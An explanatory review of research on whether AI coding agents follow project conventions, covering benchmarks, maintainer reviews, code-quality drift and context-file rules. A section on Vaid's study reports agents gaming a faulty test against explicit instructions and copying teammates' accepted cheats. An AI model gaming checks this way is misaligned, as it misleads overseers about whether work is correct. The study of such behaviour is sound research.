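Closeness is 1.0 for suggestions from the same discussion thread and 0.3 for those that share only a pull request. The program groups suggestions that score at least 0.6. Ignoring some small bonuses, two suggestions from the same thread need a similarity of meaning of only 0.5 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6), while two from unrelated pull requests need 0.75.

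The process produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 and accepted 90.4% of them. Linking the constraints to issues then gave 2,458 pairs. Human reviewers checked every pair and kept 1,787, covering 495 issues in six projects. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The accepted patches changed an average of 13 lines for the Verified tasks and 198 for the Pro tasks.

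### Pass rates and design satisfaction

A patch counts as satisfying the design if it satisfies every constraint that applies to it, and at least one does.

| Agent and model | Tasks from | Passed the tests | Satisfied the design | Violated a constraint | No constraint applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
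| Lingxi, Kimi-K2 | Verified | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi-K2 | Pro | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% |

The table omits a GPT-5 run whose published satisfaction and violation figures seem to be swapped. Across all seven runs, design satisfaction ranged from 32.64% to 50.20%.

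Whether a patch passed the tests had almost no relation to whether it satisfied the design. With Kimi-K2 in SWE-agent, 41.3% of the patches that passed satisfied the design, compared with 40.6% of those that failed. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was at most 0.12, and none of the seven results was statistically significant.

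Yu and colleagues say this calculation leaves out patches to which no constraint applied, but their published values match a calculation that counts those patches as unsatisfied. The same discrepancy affects their figures for patches that passed the tests but violated the design. For Gemini 3 Pro, the totals imply that between 28% and 47% of the passing patches violated at least one constraint, though a benchmark that only runs tests would count them as complete successes.

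The four models tested on the Pro tasks violated 377 different constraints in total, and all four violated 35 of them, or 9.3%. Yu and colleagues think these 35 probably depend on knowledge of the project that models don't pick up in general training. That is plausible, but for each of the other 342 constraints, at least one model didn't violate it, so most violations don't reflect a limit common to all four models.

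Their example of a commonly missed constraint comes from Django. Its `lock()` function tries to lock a file and should catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error raised when another program already holds the lock. An agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much broader class, so it could mistake a real fault for a locked file. Programmers generally try to catch only the errors they know how to handle, so an agent could have foreseen this problem without reading an old review, unlike the one with PostgreSQL.

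### What happened when agents received the constraints

Agents often violate constraints even after being told about them. Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their first patches. The share of patches that violated a constraint fell most with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 37.15% to 30.80%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. The share stayed above 30% for every model, and all but GPT-5 passed fewer tests after the revision.

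In Xu and colleagues' household tasks, by contrast, a model that was told the preference made almost no mistakes in handling and storing things. Code constraints seem harder to apply. In one case, the constraint was to reuse a project's existing minimum and maximum functions wherever they were available. The agent recognised that it should reuse them but didn't make them the first choice, so its patch sometimes used a new version of the same logic. Agents might do better if they received the constraints before writing any code, since they wouldn't have to rework a finished patch.

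Some of the remaining violations may be mistakes by the judge. When two developers independently assessed 318 patches, the judge agreed with them 80.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues also report that at least two of the three models agreed in 95.25% of cases, but three judges choosing at random among three labels would do so 78% of the time.

Small error rates also add up, because one reported violation is enough to fail a patch. If the judge wrongly reported a violation in one check out of twenty, a flawless patch with four applicable constraints would have about a 19% chance of being counted as a violation. Random errors would also make any real association between passing the tests and satisfying the design look weaker.

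*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns review comments into tests instead of using a model judge. Its benchmark has 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. Each task has one set of tests for the repair and another for a constraint, and the agent receives a description of the constraint. In one task, the agent has to make a data-analysis library raise an error when it meets an unsupported data type, and the error message must name the type. A patch that raises the error without naming the type passes the first set of tests but fails the second.

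Of the 644 repairs by four models that passed the first set, 221 (34%) broke the constraint. Errors by a model judge therefore can't fully explain why agents appear to break constraints they have received. But 34% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks where a natural repair could break the constraint. They also removed requests about naming and formatting, and anything else they couldn't verify independently.

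Many architectural rules would be hard to test this way, including the web shop's rule that only `data` may calculate what an order cost.

### Could the agent have known?

It is questionable to grade an agent on a constraint that appears only in a review it never saw. Some of SWE-Shield's constraints come from the review of the pull request that resolved the issue, which took place after the point in the project's history at which the agent starts work. In the Django case, the agent could have found the reversal of `distinct()`, but the reviewers hadn't yet compared the three options. Yu and colleagues also draw constraints from other pull requests across each project's history and don't describe a rule that excludes later ones.

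The human contributors often didn't know the constraints either. The extraction method counts a reviewer's suggestion as adopted when the first version of a patch broke it and the final version followed it, so each adopted suggestion corrected a person's first attempt. SWE-Shield's main results, however, grade agents on their first attempts, without a reviewer.

The constraints can still be reasonable. A contributor who read the project's history or knew its supported databases could have anticipated some of them, and a maintainer has to deal with a violation whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. But a violation rate counts both failures to use available evidence and failures to guess something the project hadn't yet decided or recorded. To separate them, someone would have to check what evidence of each constraint existed when the agent began.

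Yu and colleagues also found that some human-written patches accepted by the projects didn't fully follow the relevant constraints. They didn't publish a satisfaction rate for human patches, so it's unclear how much worse the agents did than an ordinary contributor.

### Four maintainers review 296 patches

In a March 2026 study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, which were scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by agents built on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 47 human-written patches for the same benchmark that the projects had merged into their code. For each patch, the maintainers said whether they would accept it or request changes, and why. METR didn't tell them where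 the patches came from.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated this rate as a perfect score and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark's tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency.

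METR sorted these rejections by main reason, and not all of them concerned conventions. Some patches had ordinary bugs that the tests missed. They either didn't fix the reported problem or fixed it but broke something else. The other main category was code quality, which included needlessly long code as well as failure to follow the project's standards. The study therefore can't show how much of the gap came from unwritten rules.

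The reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so a large gap could reflect either the project's standards or the reviewer's.

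### Why maintainers rejected patches that projects had merged

About 15 of the 47 human patches failed a review that they had already passed once. But the maintainers rated 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably about the final details.

METR's data can't distinguish between several possible explanations. Two maintainers of the same project may want different things. A project's standards may also have changed since it merged the patch, so that today's maintainers were judging old code by different conventions. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, which may have made them more cautious.

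Whatever the cause, the result limits what an agent can infer. The calculation for the web shop assumed that the rule about `data` either held or didn't. But suppose one of the shop's two maintainers would reject a direct query and the other would accept it. Even after reading every file and every old review, the agent could at best estimate the probability of rejection, because the outcome would depend on who reviewed its patch. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines to predict what a community would judge to be wrong, and that prediction will also be uncertain when the community's members disagree.

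The 68% is also rough because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard calculation gives a range of about 55% to 81%. An agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 62% if the true figure were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. METR's published margins of error leave out this uncertainty.

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and couldn't revise it after a reviewer's comments, while human contributors usually get several attempts. The human patches were the versions that projects had merged, so they could already include changes reviewers had asked for. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. It did make the review easier for agents in one respect, by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests.

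It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores from maintainers. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR looked only at models that led the field when released, the difference was smaller and too uncertain to interpret.

### Tests that demand unstated details

The Django test was too lenient, but tests can also be too strict and reject patches that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that the task didn't mention, and in another 18.8% they checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for.

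One task asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import the function `get_annotation`, which the original developer happened to create while making the change. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before any test can run. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives a similar example of a test that requires the exact wording of an error message introduced by the original fix.

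METR found much less of this problem. Its maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests should be more common among those. METR's sample was also small and not random.

These arbitrary details differ from conventions because an agent has no evidence from which to infer them. An agent could not work out the name `get_annotation` from pylint's code. OpenAI had to make this distinction in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Its investigator agents had access to each project's code so that they could separate ambiguity that nearby code and conventions resolve from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. The agents and a researcher judged 27.4%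 of the tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests that checked too little.

Half of SWE-Shield's comparison relies on these tests. If about 30% of the Pro tasks have serious faults, then passing or failing is a noisy measure, and it will show a weaker association with design satisfaction than an accurate measure would.

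A model can also meet an unstated requirement because it remembers the answer. One Django task needs an `edit_only` parameter but doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions from memory. Supplying an unstated detail of a well-known project is therefore weak evidence that a model could work out the conventions of a private one.

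### Newer models on Epoch AI's own work

The models in SWE-Shield and METR's study date from 2025 or earlier, and coding scores have risen since. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The research group Epoch AI has graded newer models on tasks from its regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to its own staff. The models had to gather context for themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

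*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard for employees. Most of the tasks were not programming, so the results don't show how well the models follow a codebase's conventions.

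## Extending one's own code many times: SlopCodeBench

SWE-Shield and the METR reviews judged one patch at a time. But a project accepts thousands of patches, and a lapse too small to matter in one may matter once later changes build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs.

The benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the folder as it left it, but no record of its earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only the program's required external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure and has to work with that structure at later checkpoints.

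One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, and it has five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Match code by its structure. In a search pattern, `$X` can stand for any single piece of code, and if `$X` appears twice, both places must contain the same text.
4. Add rules that select particular parts of the code, and fix matches automatically.
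5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version has to rewrite much of that code at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, while one that starts with a common interface for all languages only has to add to it. In one solution, one function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with a branch for each kind of rule inside a single loop.

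The program starts with no conventions for the agent to break, so the problems the benchmark can reveal are closer to drift than to erosion.

### Measuring complexity concentration and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues call their main measure "structural erosion", but it doesn't involve a broken architectural rule, so "complexity concentration" is a clearer name. It is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function f gets a mass:

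mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is the cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of lines of source code. Concentration is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10:

concentration = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a small search program has three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_files` | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
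| `load_rules` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 49 | 12 × 7 = 84 |

Only `find_matches` has a complexity above 10, so the concentration is 84 / 113, or about 0.74. If the agent split `find_matches` into two functions with complexities of 7 and 6, the concentration would fall to zero, even though the program would have the same decision points.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are either wasteful or duplicated:

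verbosity = (lines flagged by a rule or copied elsewhere) / (all lines)

The researchers wrote 137 rules for wasteful code, such as one for a variable that the program uses only once. If the rules flag 10 of the toy program's 74 lines, and 12 lines are copies, including 4 of the flagged ones, then verbosity is (10 + 12 - 4) / 74, or about 0.24.

### What happened over the checkpoints

The researchers tested 15 models. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model got through a whole problem without an error. This scoring is strict because the tests for earlier checkpoints still count, so one uncorrected mistake fails all the later ones. Without those older tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of the checkpoints.

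Concentration rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read the user's options with a standard library, but the last used a hand-written loop with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options and no shared helper function.

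Nearly all of the growth in verbosity came from copying. Duplication rose by 96%, while the density of lines flagged by the rules barely changed. The web shop has the same kind of problem when a page calculates an order's cost itself instead of getting it from `data`.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
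|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Concentration rose in | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% | 68% |
| Average rise in concentration per step (median for humans) | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Average rise in verbosity per step (median for humans) | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The difference in level is hard to dismiss, since even hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged only 0.33 for concentration. The difference in speed is less certain, because a step for an agent is a whole new feature in a young program, while a step for a human repository is the gap between two sampled commits, often in a mature one. The verbosity rules also draw on bad habits noticed in agents' code, so they may detect verbosity better in agents' code than in people's. Human code also got more verbose in about two thirds of the repositories.

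It is also unclear how much harm concentration does. Concentration had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better. Perhaps agents cope well with tangled functions in programs this small, or the measure misses what makes code hard to extend.

### Instructions and feedback

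Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three models, one listing bad habits to avoid and the other telling the agent to plan before coding. Both produced cleaner code. With the list of bad habits, GPT 5.5's average concentration fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But except for GPT 5.4 with the list, the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next at about the same rate. GPT 5.5 also passed every test at only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%.

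The list may have been hard to follow because it told agents to avoid both giant functions and "a ton of helper methods", which are the usual way to break up a giant function.

The code an agent starts from also matters. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares two architectures under repeated changes by agents and reports that the wording of a prompt alters the structure of one more than the other.

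More frequent and specific feedback had a much larger effect on newer models. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four of them on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. After every turn in which an agent changed code, some agents got a general reminder to review the functions they had just changed. Others got the same reminder plus a list of the changed functions whose complexity was above 6. The table shows concentration at the final checkpoint. The first column is approximate because it comes from adding published differences to the reminder scores.

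| Model | No message | Reminder | Reminder and complexity list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.43 | under 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.53 | under 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.70 | under 0.01 |

Without messages, models from the second half of 2026 still ended up with concentrated code. Haiku and Luna aren't their developers' strongest models, so the strongest ones may do better.

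With the list, concentration stayed close to zero at every checkpoint, so the decline that Orlanski and colleagues saw isn't inevitable. But much of the improvement came from splitting functions, as in the toy program. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions that were used only once back into the code that called them, just 8% to 18% of the difference remained for three of the models. Splitting can still be worthwhile, since 17 of the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM across their experiments divided the code into named concepts that a developer could test separately. The feedback didn't make the programs more correct, and one analysis suggests that combining lists of complex functions with lists of untested lines made them slightly less correct.

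A tool can easily produce this kind of feedback because counting branches requires no knowledge of the project. But the spending page's direct query would never appear on such a list, because it is in a short, simple function.

### One agent's code as the next agent's evidence

A patch that breaks a convention also makes the convention harder to infer. In the earlier calculation for the web shop, twenty independent handlers that all used `data` made a rule 87% probable. If the next agent also counts the spending page, the probability falls to 39%. If that agent then writes a second page with a direct query, the probability falls to 6% for the agent after it.

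Two exceptions outweigh twenty examples because the calculation assumes that people break a real rule only 2% of the time. That is reasonable for developers who know the rule. But an agent that doesn't know the rule may write a direct query just as often whether or not the rule exists. If so, its two pages are no evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 87%. Version history often shows whether an agent wrote the exceptions, because many coding agents name themselves as co-author in the commit message. A later agent could give those commits less weight, unless a maintainer had reviewed them carefully.

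Agents probably don't reason this way by default. In the task-manager experiments, they mostly followed the handlers closest to the new one, so a single bad example nearby could have more influence than calculated.

SlopCodeBench has this loop built in, since an agent at the fifth checkpoint has to work from the code it wrote at the first four. But it doesn't show how much of the decline the loop causes. The programs also grow and have to meet more requirements, which could make the code worse even if every checkpoint started from clean code. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately left the agent's code in place, but researchers could separate the two causes by replacing it with a well-designed solution before each checkpoint and seeing whether the decline disappears.

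### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a study of conduct, provides better causal evidence that agents follow precedent. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. He forbade them to write code that targeted particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In some experiments, the agents could also read a file of their teammates' submissions, where code that passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted".

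In teams of agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These cheats arose within the teams, so some of the gap could be due to some problems being easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted one accepted cheat in the record, which raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

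The parallel with code conventions is loose. Vaid's agents were breaking a rule stated in their instructions, while the agent in the web shop doesn't know that there is one. The cheat also solved a problem that honest work couldn't, so agents had a reason to copy it that had nothing to do with custom. But in both cases an automatic check passed the work, and later agents could take that as approval. Some of Vaid's agents gave this as their reason.

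Withdrawing the approval helped only partly. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. By analogy, a maintainer who finds the spending page's direct query should probably remove it rather than add a comment calling it a mistake, since agents could still copy the working code.

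Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but hardly at all when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Coding agents also usually start each session fresh, but they can see the earlier code itself.

### Java projects that adopted agents

If small lapses always accumulated, their effects should be visible in projects that use agents. Larsen and Moghaddam looked for such effects in 151 open-source Java projects in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026). They identified 74 projects that had adopted coding agents, based on context files and commits that named an agent as co-author, and matched them with 77 similar projects that showed no such signs. They then compared how the two groups changed from six months before adoption to six months after.

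The outcome was the number of architectural smells, patterns of dependency that often make a program harder to change. They counted four kinds:

- packages (groups of related code) that depend on each other in a circle
- packages that depend on others more likely to change than themselves
- parts that have many dependencies in both directions
- packages that have grown too large

After adoption, the number of smells rose by 1.1% relative to the other projects, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per line therefore fell, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as better architecture, because the fall came from the extra code.

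This is good evidence against rapid, general decay in established projects. The 95% interval for the change in smells ranges from a decrease of about 8% to an increase of about 11%, so a large increase is unlikely. However, six months is short, and some of the largest projects dropped out because the analysis tool ran out of memory. The study also does not show how much of the new code agents wrote.

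Larsen and Moghaddam's measure also can't detect broken conventions because, as they note, it doesn't capture what the developers intended. The spending page's query wouldn't count as a smell, since it creates no circular dependency and no oversized package. There is little evidence on actual rules. Ghimire and Damian found too few broken import rules to tell whether agent-assisted commits break them more often.

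### Smells in programs that agents wrote from scratch

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, finding that longer programs tended to have more architectural smells. They used MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer, to generate programs for five ideas, including a Pac-Man game and an online bookstore. Each idea had four prompts, each asking for more than the one before. The rank correlation between the number of lines and the number of architectural smells was 0.94, where 1 would mean that ranking the programs by length and by smells gave the same order. The researchers call this a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law".

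That name is too strong, because a program with twice as much code would have about twice as many smells even if its quality were the same. The correlation therefore doesn't show that longer programs are worse line for line. They also found that more detailed prompts made no difference to the number of smells, but the extra detail mostly described features, such as coins for the player to collect, rather than how to organise the code. All the prompts already asked for separate modules, because in early trials agents without that instruction often put everything in one file or one huge class.

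Still, more code came with more smells in these programs, whereas the Java projects grew without gaining smells. Several explanations could reconcile the two results.

One possible explanation is that agents make individual functions worse but mostly leave the dependencies between packages alone. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this because an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor found 41% more complexity and 30% more warnings from code-checking tools. They haven't tested the explanation, but it would also fit SlopCodeBench, which measures functions and copied lines.

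Another is that the Java projects already had a structure for agents to follow, and maintainers who could reject patches that didn't fit. The agents in SlopCodeBench and MetaGPT started with nothing, and no person reviewed their work.

Chapados and colleagues also found some evidence that existing structure helps. They had their four models update six published Python projects to the next release. The original code had an average concentration of 0.33, similar to the human repositories in SlopCodeBench, and agents given only the general reminder changed it by less than 0.001. With the same reminder, the same models reached between 0.05 and 0.70 in programs they had written themselves. This is partly because one release changes only a small part of a large project, so even badly written additions would hardly change the project's overall concentration. A fairer test would measure only the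 new code, or follow agents through many releases until they had written most of the project.

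## Writing the conventions down: context files in 3,346 projects

The web shop's maintainers could have added a line to a context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md: "Only `data` may query the database." The agent then wouldn't have had to work the rule out from twenty handlers. But the line would be slightly wrong, because the nightly stock report queries the database directly, with the maintainers' approval.

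Ghimire and Damian collected 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects and checked how often two kinds of statement in them match the code. Path claims name a folder or file, as in "database queries are in `data/`". Dependency rules limit what one part of a project may import.

A program extracted 41,090 path claims and looked for each path in the project. It couldn't find 5.3% of them, but many of these weren't mistakes, because the program had also picked up example paths and folders that exist only after someone builds the project. A manual review of 180 claims with missing paths found that 42% were real errors, which gives an error rate of about 2.2% (0.053 × 0.42). The rate was 3.5% for READMEs, which introduce projects to human readers.

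Slightly more than half of the real errors were there from the start. Some of these named folders in a planned layout that nobody ever built. The other errors appeared when someone moved or deleted code. Across the projects' histories, 1,151 claims went out of date this way, and developers or their agents removed or corrected 61% of them, usually in the same commit that changed the code. The study followed the typical claim for less than two months, so it can't show how often claims go out of date over longer periods.

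Paths may be well maintained because an agent gets an error when it tries to open a file at a wrong path, whereas a wrong dependency rule produces no error.

### Rules that the code had already broken

To find dependency rules, Ghimire and Damian searched the files for likely sentences and had Claude Opus 5.5 pick out the rules. It found 357. About half couldn't be checked, for example because they named parts of the system that didn't match any folder. That left 184 rules from 115 projects. Claude translated each into a list of folders and forbidden imports, and Ghimire reviewed every translation. An ordinary program then compared the rules with the code's imports, much as a reflexion model does.

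Of the 184 rules, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day developers wrote them. The program had flagged 51 rules as broken from the start, of which human review confirmed 33. Of the 51, 50 were still broken at the end of the study. Only four rules were followed at first and broken later. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file.

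The true share is probably higher. When the researchers re-examined 40 rules that the program had passed, they found missed violations in five. If the same rate holds for all 129 rules that passed, about 16 more are broken, which would bring the share to 27%.

| Rule | Offending imports when written | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Don't import MUI, a library of interface components | 132 | 74 |
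| `hopsworks_common` must not import two other packages | 127 | 124 |
| Don't import Go's standard JSON library in business code | 107 | 107 |
| Don't depend on the old `pkg/og/` folder | 21 | 21 |

Several of these rules describe how the code should look once the team has finished migrating away from a library or an old folder. This may be why rules about external libraries were broken from the start more often than rules between a project's own modules (24% versus 15%).

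### When a written rule and the code disagree

A new developer who reads the rule about Go's JSON library and then finds 107 files that import the library can ask a colleague about the mismatch, but an agent has to decide for itself what it means. If the team is migrating, new code should follow the rule. If the rule has an unwritten exception, the right choice depends on whether the new code falls under it. If the team has abandoned the rule, the agent should follow the existing code.

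Dates help distinguish these cases. The 107 imports predate the rule, so they are weak evidence against it. Violations that maintainers accepted after the rule was written would be much better evidence that it no longer applies. The fall from 132 MUI imports to 74 suggests a migration in progress, while a count that stays at 107 could mean the migration has stalled or been abandoned.

The missing exception may also be recorded elsewhere. Eighteen of the flagged rules turned out not to be broken, often because there was an exception in the configuration of a linter, a tool that checks code for forbidden patterns. An agent that read only the context file wouldn't know about such an exception.

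There is little direct evidence about whether agents follow a written rule or the existing code when the two conflict, and Ghimire and Damian propose controlled experiments on the question. In the task-manager experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents almost always followed a written rule that the existing handlers contradicted, but the rule included a statement that it took priority. Few real rules are so explicit. In a census of popular GitHub repositories that Ghimire and Damian cite, 74% of instructions to agents came without a reason.

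They advise writing down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Suppose the shop's product search handler still used the database library. The maintainers could write: "Handlers get shop data through `data`. The search handler doesn't yet, and we are moving it. The stock report is exempt." An agent could then interpret every direct query in the project correctly.

### Fourteen new violations

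Ghimire and Damian also examined 7,480 commits made after developers had written the rules, each of which changed at least one file covered by a rule. They compared the commits that had a visible trace of a coding agent, such as a co-author line, with the rest.

| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Confirmed to add a violation | 5 | 9 |
| Rate | 0.29% | 0.16% |

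The agent-assisted rate is about 1.8 times the rate for other commits, but with two fewer violations it would have been 0.17%, almost the same as the other rate. A comparison within projects gave an odds ratio of 2.6 (1 would mean no difference), with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2. The data therefore fit anything from a somewhat lower rate for agents to one about ten times as high. Ghimire and Damian estimate that detecting a 1.8-fold difference reliably would take about 54,000 commits. Some agents leave no trace, so the "other" group includes some of their work.

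New violations were rare in both groups, but this is weak evidence that anyone was following the rules, because most of these commits probably didn't need the forbidden import anyway.

### One web service, four levels of rules

In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested what happens when an agent must follow stated rules while doing demanding work. They asked agents to build the server for a blogging site, where users publish articles, comment on them and follow each other. Every version had to handle the same requests in the same way, as described in a specification of about 500 lines. Only the framework and the rules about the program's internal structure varied.

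| Level | Structural rules in the request |
|---|---|
| 0 | none beyond a named web framework |
| 1 | one rule, such as a layered architecture or a particular database |
| 2 | two rules |
| 3 | a layered architecture, a particular database and a particular library for using it |

The layered architecture had separate folders for request handlers, business logic, data access and data structures, and each layer could depend only on the one below it. The required library was an object-relational mapper, which lets a program treat rows in a database as ordinary objects. There were ten combinations of rules, each used in all eight frameworks, for a total of 80 tasks.

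Behavioural tests sent 32 requests to each finished server and checked the replies with 291 assertions. Separate programs inspected each server's structure, and a server that broke a structural rule scored zero.

The more capable combinations of agent and model lost 30 percentage points on average between level 0 and level 3. The table shows some of these combinations.

| Agent and model | Assertions passed, level 0 | Assertions passed, level 3 |
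|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 78.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4% | 53.7% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 48.0% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0% | 27.6% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 52.2% |

Even the best combination at level 3 rarely produced a fully correct server. MiniMax-M2.5 passed 78.6% of the assertions, but only 8.3% of its runs passed all of them.

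The agents generally built the required structure but got the program's behaviour wrong, although the name "constraint decay" sounds as if they stopped following the rules. When Dente and colleagues removed the penalty for broken structure, no score changed by more than 2.7 points.

However, the structure checks were lenient. They required only three of the four layers to exist as folders, and they flagged an import only if it went from a lower layer to a higher one. A request handler that skipped the business logic and imported the data-access code directly would pass, although the instructions forbade it. The instructions also banned business logic in the handlers, which the checks didn't cover. So the study shows that agents can follow the outline of a stated architecture, but not that they put each piece of logic in the right place.

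### What the lost points were due to

Dente and colleagues measured the effect of each rule by comparing pairs of tasks that differed only in that rule. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered scores by 19.3 points, and requiring SQLite, a simpler database, lowered them by 14.3. Requiring the layered architecture lowered them by 9.1. When a database was already required, adding the object-relational mapper requirement lowered them by at most another 1.5.

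Most of the fall therefore came from having to use a database, which is more than a convention. Without that requirement, an agent can keep all the data in memory, which makes the program easier to write. The 9-point fall for the layered architecture is a better estimate of how much following a structural rule lowers an agent's performance.

The causes of failure fit this. In 71% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failed runs, the server started but behaved incorrectly, and only 1% of failed runs failed mainly because they broke a structural rule. Of those 137 servers, nearly half had database queries that returned the wrong results or crashed, and another 23% mishandled logins. MiniMax-M2.5 had far fewer failures to analyse, and half of its 20 logic errors occurred because the Fastify framework rejects certain requests that have no content.

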